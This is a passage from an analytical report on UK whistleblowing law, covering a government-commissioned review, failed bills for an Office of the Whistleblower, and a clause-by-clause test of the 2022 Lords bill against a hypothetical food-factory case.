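The department excluded people with no workplace relationship, such as witnesses, journalists and parties to a business deal. Researchers could still examine who counts as a worker, so the study covered charity trustees and volunteers but not, for example, a patient's relative who notices falsified records. Grant Thornton lists further exclusions, including the police, national security, and sector-specific schemes such as the NHS's speak-up guardians.

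The firm also did not assess case law or compare the UK with other countries, which limits what reformers can take from the study. Campaigners often point to stronger laws abroad, but the study provides no evidence for or against that comparison. The courts have partly explained some of the terms that interviewees found hopelessly vague.

### How Grant Thornton gathered its evidence

Between September and December 2023 the researchers reviewed 67 publications, held 35 interviews and ran six focus groups. They interviewed 14 whistleblowers, 13 representatives of prescribed persons and 8 employers. Two of the focus groups were for whistleblowers and campaign groups, two for prescribed persons, one for lawyers and one for employers. They also analysed tribunal statistics and prescribed persons' annual reports.

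The firm planned 40 interviews but completed fewer because too few employers agreed to take part. Only two people came to the employers' focus group, and a planned group for trade unions never met.

Campaigners contributed to the study in several ways. Grant Thornton approached five whistleblowing organisations, including Protect, WhistleblowersUK and Parrhesia. It asked them for publications and for names of possible interviewees, and their representatives joined the focus groups. When Grant Thornton reports that whistleblowers and "stakeholder literature" agree on a point, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may trace back to the same organisation.

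Interviews like these can show how cases go wrong, but not how often. Tribunal statistics would not reveal, for instance, that a regulator's request for reassurance can let an employer work out who complained. But many of the whistleblowers were found through advice and campaign organisations, which seldom hear from workers whose managers fixed the problem. Grant Thornton acknowledges this, and accepts that it may have found few success stories because they are hard to find.

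The employers were probably unusual too. Some were the firm's own clients, and companies willing to discuss their whistleblowing policies are likely to have decent ones. The study therefore covers some of the worst experiences and some of the best procedures, and the ordinary British workplace is presumably somewhere in between.

For these reasons the firm did not say how many interviewees held each view, gave no piece of evidence more weight than another, and drew no overall conclusion. It defined its "observations" as perceptions drawn from participants, publications or existing data.

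### Unclear definitions

Participants complained that the terms "worker", "public interest" and "reasonable belief" were vague or too narrow. The most concrete problem is that employers' own policies are broader than the law. Employers told the researchers that they accept concerns from volunteers, suppliers, franchisees and students, and on more subjects than the 1996 Act covers, because they want to hear about trouble early. Prescribed persons do much the same.

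This is sensible management, but it can mislead people. Suppose a self-employed driver who delivers for Ellen's factory saw a poster inviting "anyone" to report food safety worries, and reported one. The factory could end his contract the next day, and he might then discover that he had no claim, even though he had followed the company's policy exactly. One interviewee from financial services brought a claim and lost it because the tribunal decided that the concerns did not qualify, although the employer had previously told the whistleblower that they did.

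The complaints about "public interest" are less convincing as criticism of the law. One employer representative wondered whether the same misbehaviour might count if a senior manager did it but not if a junior employee did. Possibly it would, because the wrongdoer's identity is relevant under the factors in *Chesterton*. That is uncomfortable for anyone who wants certainty before speaking, but it is hard to see what definition would remove the discomfort without excluding some deserving cases.

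### Where disclosures go

More employers now have whistleblowing policies, and several reported more disclosures each year. Reports to outside bodies have also risen. These bodies, known as prescribed persons, recorded 193,260 disclosures in the five years to March 2022. The yearly total reached 52,065 in 2020/21 and fell to 48,972 in 2021/22, which was still 28% more than in 2019/20.

Public administration, health and social care, and finance account for 96% of these disclosures. HM Revenue and Customs (the tax authority) receives most of the reports in public administration, the Care Quality Commission (which inspects health and care providers) receives most of those in health and social care, and The Pensions Regulator receives most of those in finance. All other sectors together produced about 7,700 disclosures in five years.

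The Pensions Regulator seems to be on that list because of how it counted disclosures. According to a footnote in the study, the regulator changed its policy for 2022/23, and its disclosures then fell by 99.9%. If it had reported at that level throughout, the Financial Conduct Authority would have reported the most disclosures in the finance sector, and the three sectors' combined share would have been lower than 96%. Some of the other bodies count every concern they receive, while others count only those that could qualify for protection.

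Grant Thornton assumed that such faults stayed constant over the five years, so it accepted the upward trend. That assumption is weak, because a single policy change substantially altered one regulator's figures. The trend may well be real, but the figures are not a reliable guide to which sectors have the most wrongdoing.

Participants and publications also pointed out that retail, construction, technology and manufacturing have no prescribed person of their own. Many prescribed persons cover a subject rather than a sector, so workers in these industries can still report some concerns to one. As an example of overlapping remits, Grant Thornton describes a building project where workers could report danger to both the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency. The gap mainly affects workers whose concern falls outside every prescribed person's subject. One employer in a sector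 without its own prescribed person had never heard of prescribed persons before the interview.

Most of the whistleblowers interviewed said they had easily found the right body through experience, research or advice. But one prescribed person said that as many as 90% of the disclosures it received fell outside its scope. The interviewees may have been better informed than most people who make disclosures, which could explain the difference. Complex cases caused more trouble. One whistleblower said that in a large international case, each British body looked at a small part and none could address the whole.

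### How employers and regulators responded

The employers described how they protect whistleblowers. One separates the staff who talk to whistleblowers from those who investigate, and the investigators learn a whistleblower's name only if the whistleblower agrees. Another checks with whistleblowers up to six months after an investigation ends to ask whether anyone has retaliated against them. A third assesses at the start of each case how likely the whistleblower is to be identified, considering for example whether they work in a small team or have already complained to a manager.

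Several whistleblowers said that their employers had ignored the concern, run a "sham" investigation or tried to bury the matter. One alleged that the employer had rewritten an investigator's terms of reference to get the answer it wanted. In another case, the employer dismissed the concerns but an external investigation later substantiated them. This was one of the few accounts in the interviews that someone other than the whistleblower had checked.

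The study does not show whether employers investigate too few concerns, because it has no figure for how many of the uninvestigated ones were serious. One employer said that 10% to 15% of disclosures lead to a formal investigation, and publications from interested organisations suggested that about a quarter of reported concerns do. Another employer said that the vast majority of reports to its whistleblowing channel are about grievances and personnel matters. A brief check may be enough for many of those.

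Prescribed persons mostly treat a disclosure as one piece of intelligence among many. It may influence which company they inspect next without prompting its own inquiry. Some lack the power to investigate individual concerns, and one representative thought that investigating every concern would be a poor use of public money. Whistleblowers had generally expected the regulator to have a duty to investigate. Confidentiality often prevents regulators from telling whistleblowers what action they took, so a person whose report led to an inspection may believe that it was ignored.

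### Retaliation, redress and guidance

Most of the whistleblowers said their employers had victimised them. They and the publications describe treatment ranging from isolation and bad performance reviews to suspension, defamation suits and reports to a prosecutor. Grant Thornton did not test these accounts against the employers' versions or work out which harms the law already covers.

The main practical protection was keeping the whistleblower's identity secret. Every employer accepted anonymous reports, but colleagues in a small team can often guess who made them. One prescribed person said it is easier to protect someone who gives a name, because staff then know whose identity to keep out of the paperwork. According to participants and the publications, only the financial regulators have a clear mandate to investigate retaliation itself.

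The interviews about tribunals mostly illustrated the problems of cost and delay in the official statistics. People called the process "soul destroying" and a "public execution". Some described employers' lawyers sending crates of documents late at night, or saying they were unavailable for long periods. Some people who won their cases gained surprisingly little. One stayed with the employer after a successful judgment and said that the employer then blocked promotions and changed the job to make leaving harder. There was no way to go back to the same judge. A few were more content. One was happy with the hearings so far, and another welcomed the low risk of having to pay the employer's costs.

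Most whistleblowers did not know their legal rights when they first spoke up. Those who later read the government's guidance often found it confusing, and one focus group objected that it tells workers the law protects them, when the law only gives them a right to bring a claim. Most of the eight employers did not regularly consult the guidance, relying instead on regulators, lawyers or whistleblowing organisations.

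The evidence about culture is the thinnest. Whistleblowing policies have become more common since 1998, but Grant Thornton could not tell whether PIDA caused this. Regulators have pushed banks and hospitals to adopt them, and other companies saw a business reason to do so. Many whistleblowers said they would not do it again. One said they would go to the press first next time, and another had blown the whistle again at a new employer after losing a job the first time. Members of a whistleblowers' focus group said they had seen malicious or spurious claims and that employers need some protection too. This deserves more weight than the same complaint from an employer because it ran against the speakers' own interest.

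### The suggestions, and the idea of a central body

Alongside its observations, Grant Thornton listed changes suggested by participants and in publications. Readers have often confused the two. The observations are at least accounts of experience, but the firm did not assess any of the suggestions for cost, feasibility, proportionality or likely effect, and neither it nor the department endorsed them.

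The proposals on the list could not all be adopted, because some conflict. Grant Thornton's appendix has one entry for widening the definition of "worker" and another for limiting changes that extend protection. Some contributors wanted specialist tribunal judges, some wanted juries, and others wanted whistleblowing cases moved out of the tribunals.

A central body appears in five places, in a different form each time:

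| Subject | What contributors suggested |
|---|---|
| Disclosure routes | A central prescribed person, office or ombudsman |
| Responses to concerns | A separate investigator, either for all concerns or only for retaliation |
| Protection | An independent body that investigates retaliation and can fine employers |
| Redress | An oversight body or adjudicator for whistleblowing cases |
| Culture | A central body for whistleblowing |

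The five entries describe different institutions, and the firm did not count how many people supported each idea, so they do not show how strong demand is. An office that receives reports and passes them to the right regulator could be quite small, while one that fines employers would need investigators, lawyers and a system of appeals.

Only one remark in the main text directly supports a central body. An employer thought one central prescribed person would suit its industry better than separate sector bodies, because its staff had no natural place to report concerns. Other employers thought the sector-based arrangement made sense.

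Supporters of an Office of the Whistleblower can still draw on the study's observations. Workers sometimes approach the wrong regulator, some cases fall outside every regulator's remit, and hardly anyone outside finance investigates retaliation. A central body might solve these problems, but contributors also proposed cheaper remedies, such as better guidance, freer sharing of information between regulators, and a duty on existing prescribed persons to protect the people who contact them. Grant Thornton did not compare the options, so its study is much stronger evidence that the problems exist than that any particular remedy would solve them.

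### The delay and the reaction

The research finished shortly after the government's expected date of the end of 2023. The business minister Offord (2024) wrote to two fellow peers on 18 March 2024 that it was complete and that the government aimed to publish the evidence and its next steps "as soon as practicable". Labour won the general election that July. The Department for Business and Trade published the research online almost sixteen months after the letter, without next steps. *Review of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* (2025), the department's web page for the research, describes the study as "commissioned by the previous government".

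A change of government explains some of the delay, but hardly a year of it. The delay also meant that MPs debated and rejected whistleblowing amendments to the Employment Rights Bill without seeing research the department already held on the subject. Parallel Parliament (2025) records that on 2 July 2025 an MP arguing for reform was still relying on the 4% success rate and figures from Protect's advice line. By the time the study appeared, its interviews were more than eighteen months old and its tribunal outcomes were older than that.

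Two days after the review was published, the House of Lords debated whistleblowing amendments to the Employment Rights Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* (2025) records the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer calling the review "jaw-dropping" despite its narrow remit, and saying that ministers now had no choice but to begin fundamental reform. She had tabled an amendment to create an Office of the Whistleblower, but held it back because of the review's significance. She did press a second amendment, which would have required many employers to take reasonable steps to investigate disclosures. Peers added it to the bill, but the Act as passed contains no such duty.

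Kramer goes further than the researchers, who declined to judge the framework. The testimony is grim, but their study can't by itself leave a government with no choice.

Protect, WhistleblowersUK and Parrhesia, three of the organisations that had helped Grant Thornton, responded in September 2025 with a joint open letter, *UK whistleblowing law is stuck in 1998*. They urged the government to introduce a duty to investigate, a statutory code of practice, and protection against lawsuits meant to silence critics. They also asked for an independent Whistleblowing Commissioner with enforcement powers, placed inside a new Integrity and Ethics Commission, whereas Kramer's amendment proposed a free-standing Office. The letter covers only what the three organisations could agree on. Their main evidence came from outside the review, chiefly Protect's estimate that ignoring whistleblowers in three scandals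 had cost taxpayers at least £426 million.

Some commentators made the suggestions sound more official than they were. The National Law Review's *A Good Start* (2025) called them "a series of recommendations". The journalist David Hencke's *Government commissioned research reveals whistleblowers have no faith in the system* presented six suggestions as the report's proposals, listing a central body first. Those six come only from the chapter on culture, and the other chapters contain dozens more.

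Harris, Morris and colleagues, who did the research, give a milder account in *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*. They describe strong practice in some places and gaps in others, and advise employers to treat the findings as early warnings. Their summary of the suggestions includes independent oversight in complex cases but no central body or ombudsman.

In *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform*, the employment law firm BDBF thought quick action unlikely while the government was so occupied with the Employment Rights Bill. Hencke feared that the government would not act on the study at all. When he asked the government, a spokesperson pointed to the changes already in the bill and the recruitment of more employment judges. The spokesperson added that the government did not regard the conclusions as firm recommendations and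 that many of the suggestions lay outside the ministry's remit. Both statements were accurate. The Ministry of Justice is responsible for tribunal statistics, and other departments are responsible for many of the regulators, which helps to explain why the campaigners' letter also asked for a single strategy across government.

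## What an Office of the Whistleblower would do

Grant Thornton's contributors suggested five different forms of central body but described none in detail. The detailed proposals come from Parliament, where two MPs and a peer have introduced six bills since 2020 to create an Office of the Whistleblower. This independent public body would set standards for handling disclosures, carry out or direct investigations, and order redress for people who had suffered for speaking up. None of the bills became law, and the Office does not exist.

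### Private members' bills

All six were private members' bills, introduced by an individual MP or peer rather than a minister. They must pass the same stages as any other bill. The first reading is a formality, and the second is a debate on the bill's principle. Detailed scrutiny and further votes in both Houses follow.

Few private members' bills get that far, because the government controls most of the Commons' time. A normal session has thirteen Fridays for these bills, and the top twenty MPs in a ballot get priority. If a bill comes up at the end of the day without a debate, one MP can stop it by shouting "object". If a bill has not finished its stages when the session ends, it lapses and its sponsor has to begin again.

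The three Commons bills for an Office were all introduced outside the ballot. Two used the ten-minute rule, which gives an MP ten minutes to make the case for a bill. Parallel Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower* (2024) explains that such a bill then has little chance unless nobody objects or the government decides to support it. The third was a presentation bill, which is introduced without a speech. Westminster Brief's *Whistleblowing Bill* describes this as "usually a procedural way of registering a policy position". Peers can introduce a bill at any time, and a ballot gives some of them priority, but a bill that passes the Lords still needs time in the Commons.

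PIDA also began as a private member's bill, but it had government support, which no bill for an Office has yet had.

### Six bills since 2020

| Introduced | Bill | Sponsor | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Office of the Whistleblower Bill (Lords) | Baroness Kramer, Liberal Democrat | Fell before a second reading |
| May 2021 | Office of the Whistleblower Bill (Lords) | Baroness Kramer | Lapsed with the 2021–22 session |
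| 26 April 2022 | Whistleblowing Bill | Mary Robinson, Conservative | Lapsed with the 2021–22 session |
| June 2022 | Protection for Whistleblowing Bill (Lords) | Baroness Kramer | Debated once, then lapsed with the 2022–23 session |
| 24 January 2024 | Whistleblowing Bill | Mary Robinson | Lapsed with the 2023–24 session |
| 18 December 2024 | Office of the Whistleblower Bill | Gareth Snell, Labour and Co-operative | Lapsed with the 2024–26 session |

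Mondaq's *A wind of change is blowing* lists the first five bills and says that each fell while awaiting a second reading. That seems to be wrong about Kramer's Protection for Whistleblowing Bill. WhistleblowersUK's campaign page, *The Whistleblowing Bill*, records that the Lords debated it on 2 December 2022, almost certainly at its second reading.

Some of these bills were never serious attempts to change the law. Robinson's first bill had its first reading two days before the session ended, so nobody can have expected it to pass. But it put a proposal on the record and gave WhistleblowersUK, whose legal panel drafted the bill, something specific to campaign for.

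Twelve other MPs from four parties supported Snell's bill. He told the Commons that Labour had backed an Office in opposition, and that he hoped ministers would include the idea in another bill if they did not want his. The Commons set the bill's second reading for 25 April 2025 and later moved it to 11 July. Westminster Brief's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill* shows no activity after the day of his speech. In May 2026 WhistleblowersUK still described his bill as the last one introduced, and there seems to have been no successor by early December 2026.

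### Amendments to government bills

Supporters have also tried to create an Office by amending government bills. These bills nearly always pass, so an amendment is unlikely to fail for lack of parliamentary time, but it needs either a minister's agreement or enough votes to defeat the government.

In 2023, Robinson and Kramer tried to create the office by amending the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill. Robinson's amendment in the Commons repeated the proposals in her 2022 bill, according to WhistleblowersUK's *The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill brings whistleblowing front and centre*. Kramer's amendment in the Lords, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill Debate*, would have created an "Office for Whistleblowers" to receive reports of economic crime only. The bill became law without either amendment.

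Kramer's Amendment 95 to the Employment Rights Bill again covered whistleblowing on every subject, but she held it back in July 2025 after the government published its review. In October she proposed a narrower amendment, which did not lead to an Office. Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill Debate* (2025) records her proposing a confidential channel for reporting fraud against public authorities and an Office to oversee whistleblowing about such fraud. Another speaker supposed that she wanted to stress the issue's importance more than to settle on that particular structure.

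The most recent opportunity to create an Office was the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 people were unlawfully killed. The bill would require public officials to be candid with inquiries. When Liberal Democrat MPs asked for an Office in February 2026, the minister Darren Jones did not commit to one but said he was "happy to look at those details" if they wrote to him, as Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026) reports. None of the new clauses that the Commons considered on 14 July 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces, would have created an Office.

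The Liberal Democrat peer Rennard argues in *Hillsborough Law Bill* that protecting officials who expose a breach of candour "may require" an independent office of the whistleblower. But the only body he describes in any detail is a commission with a different job, enforcing codes of conduct for public officials.

### Reporting under the 2022 bill

UK Parliament's *Protection for Whistleblowing Bill [HL]*, which the Lords debated in December 2022, contains the fullest design for the Office. Suppose it had become law and the Office was open by 14 September 2026, when Ellen emailed her production manager about nine batches of hospital meals with suspicious temperature records.

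Ellen would not need to be a worker. Clause 2 defines a whistleblower as anyone who has made, is making or intends to make a protected disclosure. The self-employed driver who delivers for the factory would have the same rights as Ellen, and so would a patient's daughter who found the chicken raw in the middle. The clause also covers people whom an employer mistakes for whistleblowers. If the production manager had blamed the email on one of Ellen's colleagues and cut his shifts instead, the colleague could complain too.

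The list of subjects adds regulatory breaches, mismanagement of public funds and "misuse or abuse of authority" to those in PIDA, and ministers could add more. The "misuse or abuse of authority" category might help a worker who reports alarming conduct that breaks no rule.

The bill may protect Ellen less well than the present law in one respect. Under PIDA, she keeps her protection if she was wrong but had reasonable grounds. Clause 1 of the bill requires a disclosure "made in the public interest" that "relates to" a listed matter which has occurred, is occurring or may occur, and it does not mention her belief. If the factory found its second thermometer and the readings turned out to be real, her lawyers would have to argue that her email still related to a danger that might have occurred. They would probably win, but a judge might ask why the drafters left a reasonable belief test out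 of clause 1 when they included one in clause 23, which gives whistleblowers a defence to prosecution for disclosing secrets. Adding a line to clause 1 with such a test would remove the doubt.

Ellen could take her concern to the Office, to her employer, to a regulator or other public authority, or to anyone else "to whom it is reasonable" to disclose it. A disclosure to a journalist would therefore only have to be reasonable, instead of meeting PIDA's stricter conditions.

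### What the factory would have to do

The factory must not subject Ellen to a detriment for her disclosure, or let anyone else do so. The same protection covers people associated with her, witnesses and anyone who helped her report. The factory must also answer the Office's requests promptly.

The bill contains no direct duty to investigate what Ellen reported. Clause 3 requires the factory to handle her disclosure according to the Office's standards, and clause 6 says what those standards must cover:

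- keeping the whistleblower's identity confidential
- screening, assessing and investigating disclosures
- referring them to other bodies
- telling the whistleblower what is happening
- reporting to the Office

An employer could ask the Office to accredit its scheme as meeting the standards. The value of accreditation would depend on what the standards contain. The minister would have a year to set up the Office, which would then consult Acas, the national standards body and ministers on the standards before Parliament voted on whether to approve them. Until Parliament approved them, an employer could ignore a disclosure without breaching any rule, as long as it did not mistreat the whistleblower.

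If standards were in force and the factory had not acknowledged Ellen's email, the Office could serve an "action notice" telling it what to do. The Office might require the factory to have someone from outside the production department check the logs and give Ellen an answer by a set date.

### How the Office would investigate

On 21 September Ellen loses her Saturday shifts and contacts the Office. Under clause 7 it would assess her disclosure, reject it if frivolous, malicious or vexatious, and otherwise refer it to the relevant regulator, here the Food Standards Agency. The Office could also investigate the disclosure itself if Ellen had no accredited scheme to use, if she reasonably believed that she was suffering retaliation or obstruction for using one, if someone might conceal or destroy evidence, or if the public faced a serious or imminent risk. Her case would probably qualify on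 the last two grounds, because the evidence is a set of temperature logs that somebody may already have falsified and the people at risk are hospital patients.

A complaint would have to reach the Office within six months of the act it concerns, or later if meeting that deadline was not reasonably practicable. Ellen would have until 20 March 2027 to complain about the shifts, three months longer than she has under present law.

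The Office's main tool would be the "information notice", a written demand to any person for information the Office reasonably needs. The bill's timetable could delay the answer, because a notice cannot require one before the time for appealing has run out, and the tribunal's rules must allow at least twelve weeks for appeals. If the Office asked the factory for the raw temperature data and the probe's calibration certificate on Monday 28 September, the factory could lawfully withhold them until 21 December, or longer if it appealed.

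To avoid this, the Office would have to declare the request urgent and give reasons, which would cut the minimum to 24 hours. The factory could ask the tribunal to remove the urgent status, and the tribunal's decision would be final. The Office would surely use the urgent procedure in a case like Ellen's, and might come to use it in most cases, because twelve weeks is a long time to leave evidence with a suspect.

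The factory could withhold its lawyers' advice, and individuals could withhold information that would incriminate them in most offences outside the bill. If the factory did not answer, the tribunal could order it to, and if it still refused, the Office could assume that the missing information would count against it. The bill would let ministers give the Office powers to enter and inspect premises, but leaves all the details to regulations.

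Even if the Office concluded that somebody had copied the previous day's temperatures, it could not order a recall or stop the production line. Its action notices deal with how organisations handle disclosures, and its other orders protect or compensate people. It would have to rely on the Food Standards Agency to act on the meals. But somebody with legal powers would still have looked at the logs in the autumn of 2026.

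### Interim relief and redress

The Office could make an interim relief order whenever it thought this reasonably necessary to protect a whistleblower during an investigation. Unlike the present remedy of the same name, the order would not depend on a dismissal or a seven-day deadline. Under clause 11, Ellen could ask in September for her Saturday shifts back. If the factory then dismissed her in November, the Office could order it to keep paying her. The clause does not settle whether she would have to repay the money if the Office later found against her.

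The Office would issue a redress order as the final remedy. It would have to presume that the factory had punished Ellen for her disclosure unless the factory proved otherwise on the balance of probabilities. This matters most in the mixed-motive version of her case, where under current law she wins her claim about the shifts but loses her claim about the dismissal. The bill applies the same test to every claim, which is whether she suffered the detriment "as a consequence of" being a whistleblower.

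It does not define "consequence". But the managing director admitted that he might have overlooked the lateness in somebody else, so the factory would struggle to prove that the email made no difference. Ellen would probably receive about £16,300 in total for the lost job and shifts, compared with the £700 plus an award for injured feelings that she gets now. The Office could also order the factory to take her back and penalise it for refusing, whereas an employment tribunal can only award her more money.

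Whistleblowers could obtain redress even for harm caused by negligence. For example, if a personnel officer carelessly left a whistleblower's name on a printout and her colleagues stopped speaking to her, her employer might have to compensate her.

### Appeals, penalties and prosecutions

Either side could appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the decisions of many public bodies. On most matters it would decide the case afresh, including any new evidence, and could substitute its own order. A further appeal on points of law would go to the Upper Tribunal. The First-tier Tribunal could allow an appeal against an information notice only if the information was irrelevant to the Office's work.

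A determined employer could therefore have the whole case heard again. Ellen would still be better off than she is now, because the Office would presumably defend its own order and she would not need to pay a lawyer to do it. But the bill has no rule on legal costs. It suspends ordinary notices during an appeal but has no equivalent rule for redress orders, so it is unclear whether she would be paid before the appeal was over.

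Anyone who disobeyed the Office's notices or orders would face a civil penalty. The maximum would be 10% of gross annual income for an individual, capped at £50,000, and 10% of annual global turnover for an organisation, capped at £18 million. If the factory turned over £40 million a year, refusing to pay Ellen could cost it £4 million.

Intentional or reckless retaliation would also become a crime, punishable by a fine or up to 18 months in prison, and the Office would bring the prosecutions. It is unclear whom the Office could prosecute. Clause 20 makes "a person" guilty of the offence, and only individuals can go to prison. But the offence is breaking a prohibition that applies to employers, regulators and other organisations, and the bill has no clause extending it to their managers. Ellen's managing director would argue that the prohibition did not apply to him because he was not her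 employer.

The bill also has smaller faults. It would make it an offence to lie in response to an information notice or to destroy documents, but it sets no punishment for either. One clause makes the Office responsible for prosecuting the offences "specified in Part 3", but the offences are in Part 5, and Part 3 is about the tribunal. A committee would normally catch such errors.

Clause 23 would bar any civil action against a person for making a protected disclosure, so the factory could not sue Ellen for defamation or breach of confidence. Clause 26 would repeal PIDA and undo its changes to the Employment Rights Act 1996, including the rights that whistleblowers now enforce in employment tribunals. WhistleblowersUK's *The Office of the Whistleblower* (2026), a page of questions and answers about the bill, says that the employment tribunal would "remain an alternative option". Under the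 2022 text, that would be true only of other claims, such as ordinary unfair dismissal.

### How the other texts differ

Kramer's 2021 bill was barely more than a page long. Snell's bill has only a long title, the formal statement of its purpose, and UK Parliament's official page, *Office of the Whistleblower Bill*, lists no text. The table shows what each proposal specifies.

| | 2021 Lords bill | 2022 Lords bill | Snell's 2024 bill (long title only) | Amendment 95, July 2025 |
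|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | People who make protected disclosures under PIDA or its Northern Ireland equivalent | Anyone who makes or intends a protected disclosure, or seems to have made one | "Whistleblowers", with no definition | Workers who make or intend a protected disclosure, or seem to have made one |
| PIDA | Stays; the Office consults on changing or replacing it | Goes | No mention | Stays, with new definitions |
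| Investigation | No power of its own; the Office directs and monitors other bodies | The Office can investigate in four situations and demand information | The Office would "direct" investigations | A reporting service, with no express power to investigate |
| Redress | The Office itself pays | The Office orders the employer to pay, without a cap | The Office would order redress | Redress orders, with no detail |
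| Penalties | None | Up to 10% of turnover, at most £18 million; prison for retaliation | No mention | Fines of up to 10% of global turnover, with no ceiling in pounds |

The 2021 text, UK Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill [HL]*, describes an Office close to a support service. It would keep a fund for whistleblowers and a panel of accredited law firms and advisers to help them. It would also compensate people whose disclosures had damaged their careers, apparently out of its own money, since the bill gives it no power to make an employer pay. Ministers would decide nearly everything else by regulation, including which bodies the Office could direct.

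The long title of Snell's bill is almost word for word the same as that of Robinson's 2024 bill, given in UK Parliament's *Whistleblowing Bill*, except that hers also provides for creating criminal offences and repealing PIDA. The difference suggests that Snell's bill was milder and would have kept the present law in place, although a long title is weak evidence and his ended with the usual "connected purposes". In his speech he added a function that the title does not mention, collecting data on where disclosures come from, so that someone would notice if workers in different places were reporting the same problem.

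WhistleblowersUK says the Office of the Whistleblower Bill would create criminal offences. The group's own draft, the *Whistleblowing Bill* on its website, does contain them and closely follows the 2022 Lords text, but it can't be taken as the text of Snell's bill.

Amendment 95 used the 2022 bill's terms but put them in the existing Act. According to Parallel Parliament, only workers would qualify, so the delivery driver would again lose his protection unless he counted as one. A whistleblower who lost their job could take the case to the Office even if no one had cited whistleblowing as a cause. The amendment lists action notices, redress orders and interim relief orders but does not specify when the Office could issue them or who would have to prove what. It also uses the term "relevant person", which is defined in the 2022 bill, without defining it.

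Fines for large companies would be far heavier under Amendment 95 than under the 2022 bill. A firm with a global turnover of £5 billion would face a fine of up to £18 million under the bill for disobeying the Office, but up to £500 million under the amendment for retaliating against a whistleblower. Employment tribunals would hear cases under the amendment, although they have no experience of trying criminal offences. The amendment seems to have been written to prompt debate in the Lords, and it would have needed reworking before anyone could apply it.

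### Budget, staff and other regulators

None of the four texts gives a budget or staff numbers, but the scale can be roughly estimated. Prescribed persons recorded about 49,000 disclosures in 2021/22. If a tenth of that number reached the Office each year and each took three working days to assess, assessment would need nearly 70 people. Tribunals recorded 6,842 whistleblowing claims in 2024/25. If half of those claimants went to the Office for redress instead, and each case took one official four weeks, the Office would need about 300 more people. The proportions and times are guesses, but on any plausible figures most of the money would go on deciding who had suffered retaliation and what they were owed.

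The Office's funding is also uncertain. WhistleblowersUK says that fines on organisations would fund the Office and that any surplus would go to the Treasury. The 2022 bill directs civil penalties to the Office, but it has no provision for a surplus and provides public money only for the minister's spending. The Office would collect the least in fines when employers obeyed it, so it would need another source of income.

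Kramer has called the cost of an Office a "canard". According to Parallel Parliament, she told the Lords that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, treats its own Office of the Whistleblower as a profit centre. The SEC collects large penalties for fraud, whereas the British Office would, under the 2022 bill, collect penalties only from people who ignored its notices and orders.

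Under the 2022 bill, the Office's independence would also depend on the minister choosing not to interfere. The minister would appoint both its head, the "Whistleblowing Officer", and the board overseeing that officer, and the bill does not fix their terms or limit the reasons for removing them.

The hardest omission to repair may be how the Office would work with other regulators. Snell counted 88 bodies that can already receive disclosures. WhistleblowersUK says the Office would complement them by referring cases and monitoring the outcomes, and would investigate directly where no regulator fitted or several overlapped. However, the four situations in the 2022 bill do not include overlap. The bill does count regulators as "relevant persons", so the Office's standards would bind them. The Office could serve an action notice on the Food Standards Agency for mishandling Ellen's disclosure,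 and penalise the agency if it ignored the notice.

That would give a new body considerable power over established ones, and the bill has no procedure for disagreements between them. If the agency planned an unannounced inspection of the factory for Thursday and the Office sent its urgent demand for the temperature data on Tuesday, the factory would have two days' warning. The bill allows the Office to share information with other regulators, but it does not require either body to consult the other before acting.

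## The arguments for and against a single office

Supporters of an Office of the Whistleblower say it would protect whistleblowers before they lose their jobs, investigate whether what they reported was true, protect people who are not workers, and give everyone one place to go. Parliament could provide some of this without a new body, by amending the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 or giving existing regulators more duties. The case for an Office depends on how much more it would achieve than those cheaper changes.

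### Protection before dismissal

WhistleblowersUK's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2025), a letter to the MPs scrutinising the Hillsborough Law, contains the group's fullest recent argument for the Office. The group wants the Office to be able to formally identify someone as a whistleblower. The employer would then need the Office's consent to dismiss them, move them or cut their pay. The letter cites Slovakia, which already has an office of this kind.

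Suppose Ellen had obtained this status the day after she emailed about the temperature logs. The production manager would have needed permission to take her off the Saturday shifts, and the managing director would have needed it to dismiss her. She would have kept her income while somebody looked at the logs, instead of waiting two or three years for a tribunal award.

One objection is that the rule would also protect people who deserve to be dismissed. In the mixed-motive version of Ellen's case, she had a final warning for lateness before she wrote the email. Someone in her position with a much weaker concern could report it mainly to make herself harder to dismiss, and the factory would have to keep paying her while it persuaded an official that the lateness was real. WhistleblowersUK replies that the Office would recognise personal grievances and send them back to the employment tribunal.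 It probably could in clear cases, but mixed cases are much harder, which is why tribunals hear days of evidence about them. A freeze of a few weeks seems justified to protect genuine whistleblowers, but one that lasted as long as the investigation would be hard on a small employer.

The draft bill that WhistleblowersUK attached to its letter does not contain the consent rule. It has the same broad interim relief orders as the 2022 bill, and it leaves it to ministers to make schemes for recognising whistleblowers. Under that draft, Ellen would be protected only after she had asked for protection and the Office had acted.

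Parliament could achieve part of this by letting tribunals grant interim relief for lost shifts as well as dismissals, and by extending the seven-day deadline. But the tribunals are already overloaded, and Ellen would still have to make her own case against the factory's lawyers.

### Investigating the wrongdoing

WhistleblowersUK argues that once someone has spoken up, attention should move to whether they are right, and they should be able to return to their job. PIDA gives whistleblowers no way to force an investigation.

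Critics can answer that regulators already investigate reports and know their industries. The Office would need a food scientist to assess Ellen's logs, and the following week it might need someone who understood derivatives or neonatal care. WhistleblowersUK proposes referring most reports to the relevant regulator, which would avoid most of the duplication.

It deals less well with a whistleblower who complains that the regulator did nothing. An official with no knowledge of food safety can check that the Food Standards Agency read Ellen's email, assigned it to someone and recorded a reason for its decision, but deciding that the agency's scientists were wrong takes at least as much expertise as they have. An Office that only checked the process would be fairly cheap, but it would disappoint many whistleblowers because they want somebody to agree with them.

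A referral also takes time. If Ellen wrote to the Office instead of the agency, and the Office spent two weeks assessing her report, hospital patients would eat the factory's meals for another two weeks. The Office could avoid this by forwarding any report of immediate danger on the day it arrived and assessing it afterwards.

### People who are not workers

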